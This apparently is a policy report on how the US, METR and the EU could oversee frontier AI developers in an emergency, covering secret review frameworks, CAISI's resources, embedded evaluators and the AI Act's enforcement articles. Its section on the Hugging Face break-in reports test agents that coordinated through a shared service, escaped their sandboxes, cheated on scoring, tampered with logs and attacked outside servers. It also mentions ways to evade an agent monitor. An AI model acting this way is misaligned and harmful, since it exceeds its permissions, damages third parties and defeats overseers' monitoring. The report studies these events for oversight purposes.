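OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the strongest version of the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed the model below "Critical", the top level for hacking in its safety policy. It added that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. Officials may have had stronger evidence, but they did not publish the standard they applied, and the benchmark was not due until August.

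CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light", and the public launch followed on 9 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The restriction had lasted 13 days. For this one release, the arrangement worked about as quickly as an emergency power would have, without anyone issuing an order.

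### The framework that the White House did not publish

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), though Semafor reported that leading companies had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. After the briefing, Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether the text was final. Officials decided to give the details only to participating companies. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios that just because the details were unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

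The order indicates that the document should contain rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property that apply while the government holds a model, and a way to choose the trusted partners who get early access. Drawing on accounts of the meeting, the Chinese business reporter 高 (2026) wrote in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the framework applies for now only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, and that the White House had not put any one official in charge of it. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together.

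On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The administration has since added promises and a coordinating team, but no powers. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends), to accept independent audits, and to have a board committee review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the pact "morally binding"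 and that no one announced a means of enforcing it. Unlike the June order, the commitment covers how companies control their models as well as how they release them. But an auditor who found something alarming would report to the company, and the published principles give officials no right to intervene.

In October Trump set up a four-member Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

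### Is it licensing in practice?

Critics say that developers can no longer refuse a review that is formally voluntary. OpenAI received its request about two weeks after Lutnick forced Anthropic's models offline, and could reasonably have feared a similar letter. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that companies cannot realistically decline once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Kessler's warning in July to developers who bypass the review supports this view.

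If this is licensing, it lacks the protections that licensing laws usually give applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. Without them, officials could delay a company they disliked and let a favoured one through. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them, and that the government would hold an unexamined power to deny the public access to a model. Nolan (2026) reported a worry that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the evaluation criteria or the names of the trusted partners.

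The White House denies that companies need government permission to release their models. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios shortly before the public launch of GPT-5.6, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release them. The official pointed to the clause against mandatory licensing. OpenAI's description gives this some support, since Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

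The White House's reply is legally correct, because no statute obliged OpenAI to wait, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", but it accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release within weeks. A company that needs officials' goodwill to launch a product on time is in much the same position as a licence applicant.

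The evidence of political abuse is weaker, because the administration restricted both Anthropic, with which it had quarrelled, and its rival OpenAI. Anthropic's Fable was offline for 18 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted for 13. Still, Anthropic lost a product that people were already using, at a few hours' notice, while OpenAI had time to plan a delayed launch. The criteria are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference came from the risks, the timing or the quarrel.

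### CAISI against the five preconditions

CAISI has no pre-authorized power, and its testers can see only part of what happens inside firms. It comes closest to meeting the preconditions on staff and contact but is far from meeting the one on money.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion for the 2026 financial year, according to a letter from House members posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). In its budget slides, NIST (2026) puts the current figure at $11.0 million and proposes $28.0 million for 2027. The British institute has about eight times CAISI's funding, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that the government could properly anticipate AI developments for the price of one F-35A fighter.

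These sums pay for ordinary work and leave little for an emergency. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured in Nvidia A100 hours, on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. If an A100 rents for about $1.50 an hour, this one kind of test on one family of models cost roughly $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. CAISI could run a smaller test or ask the developer to supply the computers.

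CAISI does not appear to publish a headcount. If an employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. CAISI partly meets the staffing precondition, since its testers have done creditable work, including on Fable's safeguards, and can call on colleagues in other agencies. But experienced people have left, and the centre has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). The head of NIST was still filling in as director in November.

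A new test also takes time to build. In February 2025 the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that makes them, and the first appeared 20 months later. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale kept the data private because developers' models can learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. Within a working week, officials would have to rely on tests they had already made. The ones described publicly cover hacking, chemistry and other weapons-related skills. Measuring how much a model speeds up a company's research would require data on that company's own work.

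CAISI has working contacts at every company with an agreement, which is the precondition it meets best. But companies may not know whom to call, because two White House offices made the GPT-5.6 request, the Commerce Secretary signed the Anthropic letters, and the NSA decides which models the framework covers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that administration officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the June order into effect. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials had more recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politics shape the findings, while others expect that being closer to the President will bring the centre more influence and money. In an emergency, the arrangement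 might help officials act on a test result faster, but it might also reduce public trust in that result.

### If the developer says yes, and if it says no

The developer in the test case would probably take its warning to CAISI or to someone it knows at the White House. If the developer had a testing agreement and was willing to cooperate, CAISI could start testing within days, since it has evaluated unreleased models before.

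Executive Order 14409 would add little. The NSA could find that the model was a covered frontier model if it was also good at hacking, as a model that programs well may well be. That label imposes no duties on the developer, and the 30-day review would have no release date to count back from.

Officials could then ask the company to suspend internal use and tighten security around the weights. It might agree by Friday, much as OpenAI did. The company could get help securing the weights under a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. But CAISI has no inspectors on site, so officials would largely have to take the company's word that it had stopped using the model.

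If the company refused, CAISI could only report the refusal. Lutnick could try an export letter, but it would not stop the company's American staff. Officials could threaten the company's public products or its government contracts, or publicly accuse it of breaking the September commitment. A President could also try to revive the 2023 reporting duty, but that would produce information about the model without restricting it.

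A company that has volunteered a warning might still refuse a request to stop if it believed that a rival was only weeks behind and that officials could not stop the rival either. Developers give CAISI their models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, because they expect to benefit from the testing. If officials use what they learn to shut down a company's most valuable project, other companies can end their agreements or stop volunteering warnings.

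## Who could see inside AI companies: the Hugging Face break-in and METR's reviews

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own models were responsible. US officials had a testing agreement with OpenAI, but none of them had the continuing access to the company that a bank examiner has to a bank.

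The nearest equivalent in AI is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its staff went into OpenAI after the break-in. Starting in August, they also spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

### How the break-in unfolded

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the agents' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it off the internet. But the agents could fetch software through a shared internal service, which they used to leave messages for one another and later to get out of the sandbox. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's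 answers and went looking for them.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public notice. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
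| May | Agents start leaving messages on the internal service and use it to reach the internet | One OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service, and a monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace the alert to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The service crashes; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI's incident responders find the administrator-level compromise |
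| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an attacker it cannot identify |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public and law enforcement, but not who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | OpenAI has not connected the attack with its tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, and the two companies compare evidence | Both companies know |
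| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |
| 15 September | A House committee holds a briefing with the companies and METR | |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | |

OpenAI staff saw warning signs three times before the attack, and each time the agents' work continued or soon resumed. The company acknowledges that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize in early July how significant the messages between agents were. An examiner with access to the same alerts might have asked why the tests were still running, or might have missed the alerts' significance, as OpenAI's staff did.

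The first public accounts differed on whether OpenAI had discovered the activity itself. OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had found it internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources, who said OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face went public. The later technical report largely reconciles the two accounts. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. Staff connected that attack to the Hugging Face break-in a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognized them.

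OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, a research prototype that only a few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The White House was reviewing the release of GPT-5.6 in the same weeks that the more serious problem was developing inside the company. The restricted preview opened on the day the agents took control of the internal service, and the public launch came the day after they got back onto the internet.

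### What governments did

By 16 July, law enforcement had received a report of an attack by an unknown AI system. In its accounts of the following days, OpenAI does not mention telling any government about its own role before the public announcement. In describing its initial response, the company names outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and the affected businesses, but no public authority.

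OpenAI took the steps that a regulator might otherwise have had to order in an emergency. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models and locked up their weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which was still in light use. A cooperative developer with full access to its own systems took nine days from first containment to find everything it wanted to switch off. If officials ordered a developer to restrict a model within days, it could easily give them an honest assurance that later turned out to be wrong.

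They would also have had trouble relying on public statements. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, then corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and, on 30 July, its description of the outside parties involved.

The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's briefing on loss-of-control incidents came eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and legislators introduced a bill after the break-in. California sued almost four months after the announcement. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit could force OpenAI to hand over evidence and might lead to penalties, but it began long after the company had dealt with the immediate danger.

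### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They took no payment, according to the opening of their report as reprinted by beSpacific (2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), summarizes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate sandboxes used the message board. METR found that around 700 of them joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal answers.

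OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation process. The researchers could explain how the agents had behaved. A supervisor would also have wanted to know why three sets of warnings had not stopped the tests, but that question was largely outside the investigation's scope.

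A second team, from METR and Redwood, had more time and spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI had used in July to watch its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, reports several ways an agent could have avoided the system. When the work began, OpenAI was also not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. The company has since extended monitoring to all such runs, and to all evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders with good access can evidently find serious gaps, and OpenAI acted on this one without being ordered to.

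### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, came closer to the test case because it concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held around 15 interviews. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

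METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Those scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Based on this and other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been.

That figure is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the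 Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how far the result applies to messier work.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say when a redaction mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to the report, as quoted by Brinsa, readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

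Access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed-up from AI. In its public risk report in August, as Brinsa recounts, the company described the speed-up as substantial but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

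METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. An earlier METR review (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

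METR published both November documents on the 5th. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company's policy counts an observed or expected speed-up, and Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

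Anthropic had come close to giving the warning in the test case, but it did so in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which receives these filings, checks what companies tell investors and does not supervise AI research. The best outside estimate ranged from a slight speed-up to nearly a threefold one, and it had taken eleven weeks to produce, so officials who had to act by Friday could rely only on measurements already made.

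### METR and a bank examiner

Anthropic has itself compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners. The resemblance is strongest on continuity.

| | Examiner at a large US bank | METR at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Right to enter | The law gives it, and the bank cannot refuse | The company invites METR and can withdraw the invitation |
| Continuity | All year | Six days at OpenAI for the incident; eleven weeks at Anthropic, then continuing access |
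| Duty to report to government | Findings go to the agency that employs the examiner | None announced; METR publishes its findings |
| Power to require change | The agency can issue binding orders and fines | None beyond persuasion and publicity |

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team continuing access like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six have company laptops and desks and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in each.

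Bank examiners' reports are also confidential, but the agency reads them in full and can act on evidence that the public never sees. When Anthropic removes evidence from a METR report, officials who have only the published version cannot see it either. METR lists a partnership with the British AISI and technical help for the European AI Office, but these working relationships do not make its staff government inspectors.

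A right to enter would not have guaranteed quick action, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had one and still acted too slowly. METR had no powers, yet it contradicted Anthropic's public risk report within three months and may have hastened the company's statement five days later. It could do so because it was free to publish its conclusions quickly, which bank examiners generally are not.

### Proposals for inspectors inside the companies

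The main proposal comes from Anthropic, which would itself be inspected. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to host outside evaluators permanently. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. The passage, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), cites bank supervisors as a precedent but does not say that incident reports must go to a government. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. By 15 December it plans to propose how governments could support such teams, including their funding, access and independence.

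METR had made a narrower request in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give a role to private "independent verification organizations." Congress could also use its existing subpoena power, and Mowshowitz, endorsing a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, urges it to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted findings. That would give officials the evidence behind one report, but not ongoing access to information about the company.

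Companies object to inspectors mostly because they want to protect their secrets. METR works with several competing developers, so its staff could accidentally carry a useful idea from one to another. An evaluator that holds sensitive information is also a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Government inspectors could read more than METR is allowed to publish and would face legal penalties for leaks. But after the June export order, a company might reasonably worry that officials would use what they learned against it in an unrelated dispute.

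Gyges raises the opposite worry, that the company will capture its inspectors. He argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and that its personal ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But it takes no payment from the developers for these reviews, though they supply free use of their models. By August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than six times CAISI's annual budget. Its published disagreements with Anthropic are also evidence against capture, at least so far.

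Replacing METR with civil servants would stop companies from revoking evaluators' access, but it probably wouldn't remove the evaluators' personal ties to the companies. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess. Most people with that expertise have worked for the developers, know people who do, or might want a job there later. Bank regulators limit similar risks by moving examiners from one bank to another. An AI inspectorate could do the same only if it had enough inspectors, and it would have only a handful of frontier companies to rotate them between.

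## The EU AI Office and its powers since August 2026

Unlike METR, which can work inside an AI company only as long as the company allows it, European Union (EU) officials have a legal right to examine frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, they can also fine a developer that refuses. Both powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

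The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A model is included by default if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission can add other models based on, for example, test results or the number of users, according to its guidance. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that a model will pass it, so officials can start preparing during training.

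### From an alert to a fine

The main steps are in *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Commission's online edition of the Act. Article 94 gives developers, which the Act calls "providers", procedural rights taken from a law on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The Act's AI Board consists of representatives of the member states.

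| Article | Trigger | Whom officials must consult | Time limit | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90: alert from the scientific panel | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk group | They inform the Board before acting on the alert | None | Does not arise, since the alert goes to the AI Office |
| 91: request for information | Officials need it to check compliance | Nobody | The Commission sets a deadline | Fine |
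| 92: evaluation of the model | The information is insufficient, or officials want to investigate a systemic risk | The Board | The Commission sets a deadline for access | Fine |
| 93: request for measures, up to recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; for risk mitigation, an evaluation must also have raised serious concern | Nobody | None | Fine |
| 94: procedural rights | Officials plan a measure against the provider | The provider | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent | Officials can proceed without a response |
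| 101: fine | The provider broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently | The provider | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings | The EU's courts can review the fine |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and a majority of them must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Officials can also request information or start an evaluation without an alert.

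An evaluation could give officials much better access than METR had at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Officials can demand the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. This access is for a particular evaluation, so it does not make anyone an embedded supervisor, but the rules also allow real-time information feeds for a period that the Commission chooses.

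The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluation from conflicts of interest, but it could count against organizations such as METR that already know the companies well.

### Does a "request" bind the developer?

Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The same article lets the Commission make a provider's voluntary commitments "binding" by formal decision, which suggests that a request is weaker. The Commission's guidance also describes the power as "requesting a provider" to take these steps, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

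A request for measures under Article 93 is better read as binding on the provider. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to carry out a requested measure, and a recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation) describes these requests as a way to make obligations "enforceable", according to Springlex (2024). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

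The Commission's only sanction is a fine, however, and imposing one requires preliminary findings, a hearing and a further decision. The Act does not let the Commission switch off a model itself. Article 101 grants the power to impose fines, but mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow with each day of refusal, only in a sentence on how to set the amount. In competition cases and under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to comply.

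Oddly, the Commission must evaluate a model and find serious cause for concern before it can demand that the developer reduce a systemic risk, but Article 93 sets no such condition for taking the model off the market. The Commission could therefore use the harsher measure first, though the developer would surely object that it was disproportionate. The developer could also argue from the recital that a recall is a means of enforcing obligations, so the Commission can ask for one only after a breach.

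### Interim measures

The Commission's new procedural rules give it a power much closer to an emergency order. It can impose interim measures by decision when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

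Competition law and the DSA contain similar powers, with the same prima facie test.

| | Competition law (Regulation 1/2003, Article 8) | DSA (Article 70) | AI Act procedural rules (Article 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent risk | Serious and irreparable damage to competition | Serious damage to users | Serious damage to health, safety or other protected public interests |
| Duration | Fixed, renewable | Fixed, renewable | Not specified |
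| Maximum fine for disobeying | 10% of turnover | 6% of turnover | No specific provision |
| Source of the power | The main law | The main law | Rules that the Commission adopted to implement the main law |

The main weakness of the power to order interim measures is that it comes from rules the Commission wrote. None of the Act's articles on alerts, information, evaluations, measures or fines mentions interim measures. Under the Act, the Commission had to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for fining procedures. A developer could argue in court that the Commission used this task to give itself a power that legislators never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already covers removal from the market, and that the procedural rights in Article 94 allow for urgent measures without a prior hearing. A committee of member states also approved the rules. No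 court has decided the point. A developer that challenged an interim order would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

Article 101 also doesn't include disobeying an interim decision among the refusals that can lead to a fine. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to treat the disobedience as part of a wider infringement, or send a request under Article 93 as well.

The Commission's past use of such powers gives some idea of the speed to expect. In June 2019 it opened a competition case against the US chipmaker Broadcom and announced that it wanted interim measures, which it ordered 112 days later. It got a faster result under the DSA in April 2024, when it threatened to suspend a rewards programme that paid users of the TikTok Lite app for watching videos. TikTok suspended the programme in the EU two days later, before the Commission had ordered anything. But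 that programme was new and easy to pause, and a developer might fight much harder for its most valuable model.

### Talking before ordering

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff question developers about their risk assessments and suggest improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Act does not require this policy. It allows officials to open a "structured dialogue" before using Articles 91, 92 or 93, but they can skip it.

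The dialogues began in August 2025, when developers had to start following the rules but the Commission could not yet enforce them. They give officials the established contact with developers that an emergency would require, but they did not always get officials access quickly. European officials sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed to share it in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

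The Commission first used its formal powers on 24 August, three weeks after receiving them, when it sent AI providers requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Commission would normally send a second request before fining a company that ignored the first, according to Euractiv, but Article 101 does not require this, so officials could skip the second request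 in an emergency.

By then the Commission also had to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarized in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Virkkunen said in an interview that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (summarized in Uuk, *The EU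 AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission publicly used only Article 91. It announced no evaluation under Article 92, no request for measures, no interim order and no fine.

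### How soon developers must report an incident

Officials can act quickly only if they hear about a problem quickly. The Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not.

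A signatory has two days to send an initial report if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. It has ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

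These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI found on about 20 July that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack. A report by 25 July would therefore have met the five-day limit, even though the agents had first reached the internet in May. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act.

The test case would probably not trigger any of these deadlines, because they apply to harm that has already happened. The developer might have to describe the new risk when it next updates its risk assessment. Otherwise, officials would depend on a voluntary warning, the dialogues, or an employee using the whistleblower tool the AI Office launched in August.

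### Staff and money

When the Commission set up the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. In 2025 it reported having more than 125. Both figures cover the whole office, including people who promote research, robotics and the use of AI in industry. The Commission does not appear to publish how many of the staff can test a frontier model.

Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, with few qualified outside evaluators to call on. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, which is more than the Commission originally planned for the entire office. The Commission says it had built the structures and skills it needed by August. It has also appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, to advise on testing, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules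 and new transparency requirements* (2026). Members of the scientific panel can carry out evaluations without a separate selection process, which would save time in an emergency.

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, roughly what CAISI receives in a year. The contracts cover tests for weapons-related knowledge, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and software for testing agents. The AI Office is part of a larger Commission department and has no emergency fund like the FDIC's. A decision on access can specify how fast the developer's systems must run the model for officials, which lets them shift some of the cost of testing to the developer.

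Even with better access, officials could struggle to check what a company told them. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA warned that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results independently. An official with a developer's figures on how much a model accelerates research would face the same problem as METR's readers, but could demand the evidence METR had to leave out.

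### Does the Act reach a model used only inside the company?

For the test case, whether the Act applies at all matters more than any of the procedures. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A recital adds that the obligations for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would argue that a model kept inside its own research department is the clearest example of this.

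The European Commission can argue that the AI Act's duties apply before a model is sold. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The Commission cites this wording in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, along with the duty to notify it of models still in training. It expects discussions with developers to begin during development. The argument is strongest for a model that the company intends to sell in Europe later, and much weaker if the company plans to keep the model to itself indefinitely.

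Officials could also try to connect the internal model to one already on sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat further development by the same company, based on the same large training run, as part of one model's lifecycle. An internal version of a public model might therefore fall under the existing obligations, while a model from a new training run would not. Or officials could argue that a model that writes the company's next product is essential to providing it, so the recital's exemption does not apply. That argument would be weak if the company used the model mostly for experiments.

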